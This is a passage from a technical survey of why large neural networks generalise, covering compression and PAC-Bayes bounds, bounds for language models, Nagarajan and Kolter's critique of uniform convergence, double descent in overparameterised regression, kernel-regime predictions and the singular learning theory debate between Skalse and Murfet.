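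Choosing the prior with one part of the training data and computing the bound on the rest can give a lower figure. Wilson cites an error bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a model with millions of parameters. To reach that figure with a prior fixed in advance, the sharper formula would require a network that makes no training errors and fits in about 1.6 KB. The bound therefore presumably uses a data-dependent prior, which would make it partly a test on held-out data.

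Testing on held-out data gives an even tighter bound. With 10,000 held-out images, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the expected error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error. The bounds in this section are therefore not needed to certify a network, but they are of interest because they may explain why it performs well.

### Limits for language models

Text adds two difficulties. First, log loss has no upper limit, since a model can give the actual next token a probability close to zero. Smoothing, which mixes the model's prediction with a small share of uniform guessing, caps the loss. Second, tokens are not independent, so the early bounds treated whole documents or long blocks of text as the examples.

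*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reports bounds for a model with the GPT-2 design, using blocks of 1,024 tokens. Lotfi and colleagues compressed the model by combining low-rank adaptation with a restriction to a subspace. The compressed model's expected loss was at most 12.09 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing, and its error in predicting the next token was at most 96.17%. For the uncompressed model, the bound on the loss was 65.37 bits, which is vacuous.

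Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, note that document-level bounds require compressing a model more than a hundredfold, which severely degrades its performance. They instead build on a later method by Lotfi and colleagues that treats each token, given the text before it, as an example. The resulting bound limits how much the loss would change if someone redrew each next token from its true distribution while keeping the preceding text. This guarantee is narrower than one about performance on new documents.

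Finzi and colleagues studied compute-optimal models, which divide a fixed computing budget between parameters and data so as to minimise the loss. This takes about 20 tokens per parameter. If the model stores each parameter in b bits, its complexity per token is

C = (parameters/tokens) × b ln 2,

or about 0.1 for b = 3. In earlier token-level bounds the largest term was proportional to √C. Finzi and colleagues made it proportional to C by taking into account how little the loss varies from token to token. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, they estimate the terms as follows.

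| Source of the term | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Complexity C times the loss of random guessing | 1.2 |
| Smoothing | 0.5 |
| Rounding the weights | 0.1 |
| Variation of the loss between tokens | 0.03 |

The total is about 1.8 nats, so a model with a training loss of 2 nats has an expected loss of at most 3.8. Random guessing gives about 11, so the bound is far from vacuous. It is still loose, because the real gap between training loss and expected loss almost disappears when a model sees each token only once.

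They evaluated the bound on Pythia models, rounding each weight to 4 bits. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because rounding damaged it too much. The bound fell as the models grew, but its two largest terms stay constant when the number of bits per weight is fixed. The improvement therefore comes from the two smaller terms and the lower training loss. The guarantee covers a rounded and smoothed copy of each model.

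A second argument estimates complexity without counting parameters. A sender and a receiver train identical models on each token as it arrives. The sender can encode each token using the current model, so the length of the whole message is the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting the length of the same text encoded with the final model gives an estimate of the information the model has learned. For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of the parameter count, so the information per token falls with scale. The estimate exceeds the size of the rounded file for all the models tested, and the fitted curves for the two cross only at 20 to 30 billion parameters. The estimate is also not a proven upper limit, because a shorter encoding of the text might exist.

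### Limits that rise as the data grows

Nagarajan and Kolter tested how norm-based bounds change with the sample size. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on different numbers of digit images, updating the weights after every image. To make the networks comparable, they stopped training each one when 99% of its training images had a margin of at least 10.

The test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), but the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error to 37% of its earlier value and made the bounds nearly five times as large. The bounds grew because the weights moved further when there were more examples to fit. The distance from initialisation grew at least like n^0.4 and the product of spectral norms like n, which outweighed the √n in the denominator. The older bounds based on parameter counts are also huge, but they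 shrink as n grows.

Requiring a larger margin γ did not remove the problem. In a simpler task described on the Locus Lab's website, the bounds still rose over most of the range when γ was set to the median training margin, even though that choice already allows an error of 50%. The problem was less severe when each update used a larger batch of images, so the bounds do not always rise. But the rise shows that norms can grow for reasons unrelated to worse generalisation.

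### A linear classifier that uniform convergence cannot explain

Nagarajan and Kolter then argued that a better choice of norm would not fix the problem, because nearly all these bounds rely on uniform convergence. Such bounds limit the difference between training error and expected error for every classifier in a class at once. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the bound is nearly vacuous even when the class is made as small as possible by keeping only the classifiers that training produces.

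Each input in the example has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The signal is a fixed vector s of length 2/√n for the positive class and −s for the negative class. The noise coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance 32/D. Training takes one gradient step from zero weights, which adds up the n training inputs after reversing the sign of those in the negative class. The signal weights become ns, and the noise weights become the sum of the training noise vectors with the same signs reversed.

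On a new input, the signal contributes n × 4/n = 4 towards the right answer. The new noise is unrelated to the stored noise, so it contributes a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/D). With D = 1,000n, the standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier misclassifies about one new input in 26,000.

Reversing the sign of all the noise coordinates in the training set, while leaving the signals and labels unchanged, makes the classifier get every example wrong. The classifier has stored each example's original noise vector, whose squared length is about 32, so the reversed noise contributes about −32 and the total is about −28.

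The flipped data set is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ may fail on a fraction δ of possible training sets, but these must be the same sets for all classifiers. If δ is at most 1/4, the bound must hold for both the training set and its flipped version for at least half of all training sets. A classifier trained on such a set has an expected error near 0 but an error of 1 on the flipped set. The bound must therefore be close to 1, even though every classifier in the class has a low expected error.

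Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network misclassified all of them. Its decision boundary lay between the spheres almost everywhere but bulged around each training point. They conjecture that large networks in general learn functions that are simple on a large scale, with small irregularities that rarely affect new inputs.

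### Ways around the result

The argument requires a two-sided bound, which also limits how far the training error can exceed the expected error. The classifier's error on the flipped data is higher than its expected error, which is harmless in practice. The argument might not apply to a truly one-sided bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter show that it does apply to existing PAC-Bayes bounds, even though these are stated as one-sided. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

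File-size bounds apply to a single network without random noise, as Wilson stresses, but the theorem still covers them because Hoeffding's inequality works in both directions. In the linear example, the weights contain a record of the training noise, so for most training sets the file must be so large that the bound is nearly vacuous. A network with a small enough file cannot have this problem, so the theorem leaves existing compression bounds intact. It does show that some classifiers generalise well without being compressible.

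Another approach is to prove a bound for a simpler stand-in and add the rate at which the real classifier disagrees with it on new inputs. This is a form of derandomisation, which transfers a guarantee from a noisy or simplified network to the original. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a stand-in with only a few weights, which has a tight bound. The original disagrees with it on one new input in 26,000, so the original's error is also tiny. Nagarajan and Kolter consider this stand-in and reply that uniform convergence cannot extend its bound to the original. Adding the disagreement rate works because it relies instead on noise in new inputs being unrelated to noise in the training data. For a real network, one could estimate the disagreement from new, unlabelled images, but would first need to find a stand-in that is both simple and accurate.

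Some recent work avoids altered networks altogether. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* is the title of a 2025 paper on bounds for models exactly as trained. Li and Xu also bound the original network, using a complexity measure specific to its weights. Simplified, their limit on the gap of a fully connected network is

√[(1/n) Σ (width of layer + width of previous layer) × r],

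summed over the layers. Here r is roughly the number of directions in which the previous layer's features vary appreciably across the data. In their widest digit classifier, several layers with 4,096 units used fewer than 20 such directions.

Li and Xu's unconditional theorem depends partly on the features of all possible inputs, which nobody can observe. The version that uses only training data requires that directions which look unimportant in the sample also be unimportant in the population. They leave showing when this holds as an open problem.

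| Network | Parameters | Li and Xu's measure (the sum above) | Limit on the gap, constants set to 1 | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, width 64 | 6.0 million | 64 million | 33 | 0.021 |
| Digits, width 4,096 | 115 million | 48 million | 28 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 8.8 million | 13 | 0.075 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 2.6 million | 7 | 0.058 |

Unlike a parameter count, the measure falls as networks get larger. It roughly follows the gap among the image networks, but among the digit networks it falls steadily while the gap shows no trend. The bounds are all vacuous because they exceed 1, the largest possible gap. For both image networks in the table, the measure is larger than the parameter count.

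The linear example also applies to this theory. Li and Xu's proof also works for one minus the loss, so their bound is two-sided. The bound depends on the data only through how much the inputs vary in each direction, which flipping the noise does not change. It must be close to 1 for the flipped data, so it is also close to 1 for the original data.

### Has the programme succeeded or failed?

Wilson argues that PAC-Bayes and file-size bounds already explain why large networks generalise. Zhang and colleagues had proposed that any good measure should distinguish natural data from randomised data, and these bounds do. They penalise a model for needing a long description once trained, not for being able to fit noise. Wilson also rejects the objection that compression bounds describe unrealistic networks, arguing that networks confined to a subspace often perform nearly as well as the originals.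 That may be true for small image tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with the 94.1% limit for ImageNet and with the severely impaired language models that Finzi and colleagues describe.

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in 2026. Chan believes that Nagarajan and Kolter's result, like the random-label experiment before it, severely damaged attempts to extend statistical learning theory to deep networks. Chan thinks a successful theory must depend much more closely on the training algorithm and the data, and that nobody has produced one.

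Chan is right that norm-based bounds fail to explain generalisation, but goes too far in applying the same verdict to compression-based bounds. Those are non-vacuous for some real tasks, and the linear example does not contradict them. Wilson's paper does not discuss Nagarajan and Kolter's result. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what an explanation has to provide.

A file-size bound shows that a network will generalise if it fits its training data and has a short description. The length of that description is measured after training, and the bound does not explain why it is short. To reproduce 50,000 random labels from ten classes, a network's file must typically contain at least 50,000 × ln 10 = 115,000 nats, or about 21 kilobytes, which puts the limit on the gap between training and test error above 100 percentage points. The same architecture and training procedure can therefore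 produce a compressible network or an incompressible one, depending on the labels.

True labels make a short description possible, but they do not guarantee that training will find it. Other settings of the same weights fit the training images equally well but fail on new ones. The bound correctly gives those networks a poor guarantee, but it does not explain why gradient descent avoids them. Measuring λ̂, which tracked how coarsely one could round Pythia's weights, does not explain this either.

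Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the information in a model depends on the measured loss curve, so a different curve would have given a different answer. They can relate the ease of rounding large models to the curvature of the loss, but they can't explain why the curvature has that pattern. To overcome this limit, a theory would have to predict the description length from the architecture, training method and data before anyone trains the network.

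## Overparameterised regression solved exactly

Linear regression is simple enough that we can predict its error from theory before fitting it, even when it has more parameters than examples. Each example has an input x of d numbers and a label y = β·x + noise, where β lists the true coefficients and the noise has variance σ². The loss is the squared error, so the excess loss is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and β·x. Dividing it by 2σ² converts it to nats.

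### The error falls twice

Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables. For d up to n − 2, the expected excess loss of least squares is σ²d/(n − d − 1), as given earlier. At d = n − 1, n and n + 1, the expected excess loss is infinite.

Once d exceeds n, infinitely many lists of coefficients fit the training data exactly, and the error depends on which one we choose. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove that for d of at least n + 2 its expected excess loss is

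‖β‖²(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n − 1),

where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared true coefficients.

The first term measures the signal that the fit misses. The n training inputs span only n of the d dimensions, and the minimum-norm solution has no component outside that span. On average, n random dimensions capture a fraction n/d of the squared length of β.

The second term comes from fitting the noise in the labels. Near d = n, some training inputs are nearly linear combinations of the others, so matching their noisy labels requires huge coefficients. The term is σ² times a sum of n reciprocals, each of a sum of d − n + 1 squared standard normal variables. Each reciprocal averages 1/(d − n − 1) when d is greater than n + 1, but its average is infinite when d is n or n + 1. A typical training set still gives a finite error in those two cases, and the average is infinite because rare training sets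 give extremely large errors.

The table gives the excess loss for n = 100, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. Always predicting zero has an excess loss of 1. In the middle columns, the true function depends on exactly the d inputs the model has. In the last column, it depends on 200 inputs, and the model has d of them, chosen at random.

| d | From noise | From missed signal | Total | Total with d of 200 inputs |
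|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0045 | 0 | 0.0045 | 1.06 |
| 50 | 0.041 | 0 | 0.041 | 1.56 |
| 90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 6.45 |
| 99 to 101 | infinite | at most 0.01 | infinite | infinite |
| 110 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 5.94 |
| 125 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 2.23 |
| 200 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.0044 | 0.90 | 0.90 | – |

Researchers call this pattern *double descent*, because the error can fall, rise to a peak near d = n, and fall again. In the last column, the error is lowest with all 200 coefficients, twice the number of examples. No model in that column with fewer coefficients than examples has a lower error than predicting zero.

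The second fall does not always go that far. In the fourth column it ends at d = 125, and the error then climbs towards 1 because the fit misses more and more of the signal. Belkin and colleagues also show that if an analyst knows which inputs matter most and adds them in that order, the best d is at most n. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better.

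More data can also make predictions worse. With 100 coefficients, going from 80 to 98 examples raises the expected excess loss from 0.37 to 3.94, because the number of examples gets close to the number of coefficients. A penalty on the squared coefficients removes this peak in the loss. With the best penalty, the same extra data lowers the expected excess loss from about 0.30 to 0.19.

### Why gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution

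Gradient descent on the squared error finds the exact fit with the smallest coefficients, without an explicit penalty on their size, if it starts from zero and its steps are small enough. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof. The gradient is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the coefficients stay in the space those inputs span. That space contains only one exact fit. Any other exact fit adds a component at right angles to every training input, which increases the sum of the squared coefficients without changing any training prediction.

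For example, with a single training input (1, 2) and label 5, any coefficients with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit the data. Gradient descent from (0, 0) moves along the direction (1, 2) and stops at (1, 2), whose squared length is 5, compared with 25 for the fit (5, 0). Starting from (2, −1) instead leads to (3, 1), because training never changes the component of the coefficients at right angles to the input. The result therefore depends on the starting point as well as the algorithm.

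### A threshold for what the fit learns

Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Let μᵢ be the variance of the inputs along the i-th principal direction, and let vᵢ² be the part of the target's mean square that comes from that direction. Ridge regression minimises the total squared error plus α times the sum of the squared coefficients. If d is larger than n, its solution approaches the minimum-norm solution as α goes to zero.

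A single number κ then determines which directions the fit learns. It is the positive solution of

n = Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ) + α/κ.

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) calls the fraction Lᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ) the *learnability* of direction i. It is the average share of the true coefficient that the fit recovers, and it is close to 1 where μᵢ is far above κ and close to 0 where μᵢ is far below it. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) notes that κ is sometimes called the signal capture threshold. As n grows, κ falls, so the fit learns directions in order of their variance, highest first.

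The expected excess loss is

E₀ × [Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ²] − σ², with E₀ = n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²).

The sum in square brackets is the signal that the fit fails to recover. The factor E₀ measures how much overfitting increases the error, since a model trained on pure noise has an expected squared error of E₀σ² on new labels. If all the variances are equal and α is zero, every Lᵢ is n/d, and the formula gives the earlier result with d − n in place of d − n − 1. The formula is a large-sample approximation, and Hastie and colleagues prove bounds on its error when the inputs are linear combinations of independent variables and the variances meet certain conditions.

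The fractions Lᵢ have the same form as MacKay's s/(s + α), so their sum counts effective degrees of freedom. MacKay's count has a threshold of α/n in place of κ. Rearranging the equation for κ gives

κ = α/n + κ × (Σ Lᵢ)/n,

so κ is larger than α/n, and the limited sample acts like an extra penalty. Since α/κ cannot be negative, the effective degrees of freedom cannot exceed n, whatever d is. Simon and colleagues prove this limit for every finite sample, without the approximations behind the error formula. An exact fit with more coefficients than examples uses exactly n degrees of freedom, so learning one direction better means learning others worse.

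With 100 examples, ten strong directions of variance 1 and 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.001, the minimum-norm solution has κ = 0.109. The fit recovers 90% of each strong coefficient and 0.9% of each weak one. The strong directions use 9 of the 100 degrees of freedom, and the weak ones share the other 91. With a signal of mean square 1 and σ² = 0.04, as before, it makes a large difference whether the signal lies in the strong or the weak directions.

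| Model with 10,010 coefficients, fitted exactly to 100 examples | Excess loss |
|---|---|
| Signal in the ten strong directions | 0.015 |
| Signal in the weak directions | 1.08 |
| All directions with equal variance | 0.99 |

All three rows have the same parameter count, sample size and training error. The first two also use the same inputs and training procedure, and differ only in the true function. This is how a model that can fit any labels may still generalise well on some tasks, as the networks in the random-label experiment did. In the second row, the fit does worse than predicting zero because part of the weak signal shows up as spurious coefficients in the strong directions.

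### When fitting noise is harmless

The model in the first row reproduces every noisy label, yet the noise adds little to its error. E₀ is 1.098, so fitting pure noise would add only about 0.1σ².

The 10,000 weak directions explain why. They give each training input a component of squared length 10 that is almost unique to it, since the weak components of two inputs have an inner product of only about 0.1. The fit matches an error e in one label by adding e/10 times that example's weak component to the coefficients. This changes the prediction for a new input by about 0.01e. The contributions of 100 examples have random signs, so they add up to about 0.1e, or 0.01σ² in squared error. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier stored its training noise in much the same way. The weak directions also limit the coefficients in the strong directions, much as an explicit penalty of α = 10 would.

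Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, state general conditions. Sort the variances from largest to smallest and treat those after the k-th as the tail. Two effective ranks describe the tail:

r_k = (sum of the tail)/(its largest member),

R_k = (sum of the tail)²/(sum of the squares of the tail).

Both equal the number of directions in the tail if all of them have the same variance, and both are smaller if a few dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. If k* is well below n, the expected excess loss from noise is, up to constant factors,

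σ² (k*/n + n/R_k*).

The first term is the usual error from estimating the k* strong directions, and the second is the error from noise absorbed by the tail. In the example, k* is 10 and both effective ranks of the tail are 10,000, so the sum is 0.1σ² + 0.01σ² = 0.11σ², close to the 0.098σ² obtained from the exact value of κ. Fitting noise becomes harmless as n grows if k*/n and n/R_k* both go to zero. Preserving the signal also requires r₀, the total variance divided by the largest variance, to be small compared with n.

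These conditions are hard to meet together, since the tail must be long and flat but its total variance must stay small. Only a narrow range of fixed, infinite lists of variances meets all three. Bartlett and colleagues show that μ_k = 1/(k ln²(k + 1)) does, while μ_k = 1/k² does not.

With eigenvalues 1/k², r_k is only about k, so k* grows in proportion to n. The formula for the error gives E₀ = 2, so fitting noise adds about σ² to the error however many examples there are. With eigenvalues 1/(k ln²(k + 1)), the added error goes to zero, but very slowly. By the same formula, it is still about 0.1σ² at a million examples and 0.04σ² at a trillion.

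The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n. The variances can fall exponentially, provided every direction also has the same small amount of extra variance. The total extra variance must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues regard this as the more typical case, and it resembles the example with ten strong directions. In their setting, harmless fitting of noise requires many more parameters than examples, because the fitted noise has to go into unimportant directions.

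*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) separates how much fitting noise raises the error from whether the model can learn the target. If R_k is large compared with n for some small k, the exact fit is nearly as good as the best-tuned ridge regression, even when both are poor. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) uses a similar condition for classifiers, and its results suggest that the condition is necessary there as well.

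According to *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), every exact fit along the double descent curve stores the same amount of information about its training labels, but how much of the stored noise affects predictions on new inputs depends on d.

### How wide networks become linear

A network's output f(x; w) is not linear in its weights w, but close to the random initial weights w₀ it is approximately

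f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀),

where ∇f lists how much the output changes per unit change in each weight. If training moves the weights only slightly, this amounts to linear regression with the d entries of ∇f as inputs and the change in the weights as coefficients. The change starts at zero, so gradient descent on the squared error finds the smallest change that fits the data.

Very wide networks meet this condition under the usual mathematical scaling of their weights. The change in output is spread across many weights, so each one needs to move only a little, and ∇f barely changes. This is the kernel regime, or lazy training. Atanasov and colleagues note that rescaling a network's output can keep a narrower network in this regime.

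The prediction depends on the features only through the products

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀)·∇f(x′; w₀),

a function called the neural tangent kernel. Regression with a kernel needs only an n × n table of these products, so one can compute the result of training an infinitely wide network. The kernel's eigenfunctions φᵢ take the place of the principal directions. They are the functions for which averaging K(x, x′)φᵢ(x′) over inputs x′ gives μᵢφᵢ(x), and the eigenvalues μᵢ replace the variances in the formulas above. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) notes that Bayesian networks also turn into kernel methods at infinite width, but with a different kernel.

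Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, used methods from statistical physics to derive a general error formula equivalent to the one above. Neither they nor Simon and colleagues prove it for neural tangent kernels. Simon and colleagues assume that replacing the kernel's features with independent normal variables of the same variances does not change the error. The features of a real network are not independent, which is why Bartlett and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to the neural tangent kernel. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the formulas work for real data.

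### Predictions on real images

Canatar and colleagues computed the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients numerically, then compared the predicted errors with those of actual kernel regression. The two matched closely for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The theory also explains why telling 0 from 1 takes fewer examples than telling 8 from 9. The eigenvalues are nearly the same for both tasks, but the first target lies more in the leading eigenfunctions. When the researchers added noise to the labels, the error peaked as predicted.

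Simon and colleagues also found good agreement for trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 units, on two-class versions of both data sets. Finite width limits this agreement. In a test by Canatar and colleagues, a network with 50,000 hidden units and 25 inputs followed the kernel prediction only up to a certain sample size, beyond which its random initial weights added to the error.

These predictions require the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, which normally come from a large sample of labelled data. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, used generalised cross-validation, which needs only the training set, and proved that it approximates the same formula under a standard assumption about random matrices. The method multiplies the training error by a factor computed from the training features. They tested it on kernels taken from ResNets, most of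 them pretrained on ImageNet, over many sample sizes and penalties. Across five combinations of network and data set, the correlation between its estimates and the measured squared error ranged from 0.979 to 0.999. Estimates based on the size of the coefficients correlated negatively with the measured error (−0.48 to −0.79), so they failed here as they had for trained networks.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) avoid computing the kernel's eigenfunctions in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*. They consider kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, which include the tangent kernels of fully connected networks. For these kernels, the eigenfunctions are approximately Hermite polynomials in the principal directions of the images. Each polynomial's eigenvalue is the product of the variances of the directions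 it multiplies together, times a constant that depends on its degree. The covariance of the pixels and a polynomial decomposition of the target were enough to predict how the error falls with n on ImageNet, on photographs of house numbers and on a much larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10.

The approximation breaks down if the kernel is too narrow or, for some kernels, if the data has too few effective dimensions. It also worked less well for handwritten digits and tables of numbers than for complex photographs, whose statistics are closer to a normal distribution.

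These formulas give a finite error for an infinitely wide network, which has infinitely many parameters, and that error agrees with measurement. Having more parameters than examples is therefore not harmful in itself. d is also the wrong quantity to plot the error against, because the error depends on the eigenvalues, how the target is spread over the eigenfunctions, the noise and n.

### Where kernels fall behind trained networks

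The limit on effective degrees of freedom makes some functions nearly impossible for a kernel to learn. An example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Simon and colleagues show that, for strings of odd length m, at least 2^(m−1) independent functions must share the n degrees of freedom, and full parity is the hardest of them to learn. With 31 bits and a million examples, a fully connected network in the kernel regime recovers at most 0.1% of the full parity function.

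Kernels have also done worse than finite networks on ordinary images. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) reports that the best kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network classified 77.43% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. That was a record for a pure kernel method at the time, but the corresponding finite networks were 5 to 6 percentage points better.

Wei and colleagues got much better kernels by computing ∇f at the weights of networks already trained on ImageNet. They compared kernel regression with ordinary further training of the same networks.

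| Data and network | Test error, kernel | Test error, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 21.3% | 15.3% |

The kernels still made roughly 20% to 55% more errors, and much of their accuracy came from features that the networks had learned earlier. Wei and colleagues found that training on ImageNet made the eigenvalues fall off more slowly, so that more directions mattered, which by itself should increase the error. The kernels generalised better because the target now lay much more in the leading eigenfunctions.

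It is less clear how much of the gap between kernels and networks comes from feature learning. Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, found that infinitely wide kernels did worse than finite networks even when feature learning was disabled in the networks. Sernau attributes the gap partly to plain stochastic gradient descent, and reports that a different infinite-width limit, modelled on the Adam optimiser, closes it. If so, the gap in accuracy is a poor measure of what feature learning contributes. This result does not extend the exact formulas to such models, because Adam rescales the step for each weight separately. Its steps can therefore leave the span of the training gradients, and it need not find the minimum-norm solution.

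The kernel still predicts some of a network's behaviour when features change during training. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks outside the kernel regime on single polynomials, and the networks learned polynomials with larger kernel eigenvalues sooner. Training time was roughly proportional to 1/√μ, where μ is the eigenvalue. The result describes training speed on fresh data and does not give the error on a limited sample.

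In the kernel regime, the architecture and initial weights fix the features before training. The formulas then predict how well those features will work for a given target. They do not predict which features a network will learn when training can change them, and the improvement from training on ImageNet came from such a change in features.

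## Why training finds functions that generalise

The kernel formulas apply only while a network's features stay fixed. Singular learning theory also covers networks whose features change, so it might explain how training arrives at a good function. But Joar Skalse, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that the theory shows only that a model with more parameters than examples can generalise, not why neural networks do.

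### The parameter–function map

The argument rests on the parameter–function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with them. If we draw weights at random, each function f has a probability P(f), the share of weight settings that produce it. If we then discard every setting that gets a training example wrong, the remaining functions keep their relative probabilities, so any preference among them was already present in P(f) before we used the training data.

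Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any map from weights to functions. They guarantee that a Bayesian learner does well when enough weight settings come close to the true function, whatever that function is. To conclude that networks do well on photographs, we also need to know that enough of their weight settings come close to a function that labels photographs correctly. Skalse thinks they do, but the theorems don't establish it.

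Skalse illustrates this with a polynomial that has 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

In Skalse's example, the only training example is x = 1 with label 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and the constant is the simplest. Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient λ, because it leaves the most directions in which the weights can move without changing the function. If so, the learner would be biased towards the most complex candidate and would generalise worse than an ordinary polynomial model.

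### Working out the example

The rules for λ given earlier lead to a different result. If the inputs cover an interval and the labels have normally distributed noise, the excess loss is, up to constant factors, the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. These coefficients share no weights, so λ is the sum of their contributions.

If a product of k weights should equal zero, its squared error is the square of that product, which has λ = 1/2 and multiplicity m = k. If the product should equal 1, the loss is curved in one direction and flat in the others, so λ is again 1/2, but m is 1. Each coefficient therefore contributes 1/2 in either case, and all five candidates have λ = 5/2. Only the multiplicity differs. (When losses add, so do the amounts by which their multiplicities exceed one.)

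| Function | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 |
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 |

The multiplicity enters the free energy through the term −(m − 1) ln ln n, so the advantage of x⁴ over the constant grows only like 4 ln ln n. If each weight has a uniform prior between −2 and 2, a random setting is about 31 times as likely to have all five coefficients within 0.03 of those of x⁴ as of those of the constant. That tolerance corresponds to roughly a thousand examples. At a tolerance of 0.001, which corresponds to roughly a million, the ratio is 122. The ratio therefore grows fourfold over that range, whereas a difference of 1/2 in λ would have multiplied it by about 30.

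If every input equals 1, as in Skalse's single example, even this difference disappears. The loss then depends only on the sum of the coefficients, which always changes with θ₁, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 for every candidate.

With enough data covering an interval, the 15-weight model has an excess loss of 2.5/n. This is the same as for an ordinary polynomial with five coefficients, and a third of what the classical rule gives for 15 parameters. So Skalse's expectation that it would generalise worse is wrong for large samples. With few examples, the model is biased towards x⁴, but λ isn't the cause.

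The main conclusion still holds. The model favours x⁴ only because of how its designer distributed the weights, and reversing the order would make it favour the constant. A small change to the model also produces the difference in λ that Skalse wanted. If the coefficients, from x⁴ down to the constant, are θ₁, θ₂², θ₃³, θ₄⁴ and θ₅⁵, then λ is 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant. The less plausible function can therefore have a low λ, as with the lookup table that Lau and colleagues constructed.

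### Can generalise, or does generalise?

Murfet replied by separating two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all, when criteria such as Schwarz's seem to rule it out. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, apart from doubts about finite samples, the conditions on the variance of the loss, and the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. Murfet conceded that this is open, and that nobody knows what distinguishes networks from other singular models or what makes data "natural". Skalse agreed that the second question was exactly the criticism.

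Murfet and Skalse still disagree about what the theory contributes. A single draw from the posterior has an excess loss of (λ + ν)/n, so Murfet thinks the second question reduces to why λ + ν is small for networks on natural data. Skalse accepts the reduction but expects to learn more from studying the map directly. Skalse also argues that good results with unlimited data need no new theory, since classical bounds already guarantee them for any class with a finite VC dimension. That is true, but the classical guarantee may require vastly more examples than the λ/n law implies, if that law already holds at realistic sample sizes.

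Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that singular learning theory does take the map into account. The value of λ depends on the data distribution, the prior and the map together, and the λ/n result does describe generalisation for Bayesian learners. Foré is right about the definition, but the theorem takes λ as an input, so someone still has to show that λ is small for the combinations of distribution, prior and map that occur in practice.

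The bound by Nagayasu and Watanabe is a step in that direction, since it implies that λ is low when a large ReLU network learns a function that a small network can compute. Applying this to natural data requires assuming that a small network can closely approximate whatever generates the data, which is an assumption about the world rather than a theorem about learning.

A more general argument applies to any map with a short description. As in the earlier argument about compression, a function that many weight settings produce has a short description, about log₂(1/P(f)) bits once the map is known. A function without a short description must therefore have a low probability. This explains why no simple map favours complicated functions, but it holds for polynomials as well as for networks, and it allows a simple function to have a low probability too. It therefore doesn't explain why the simple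 functions that people find useful have a high probability in networks.

### Drawing weights until the data fit

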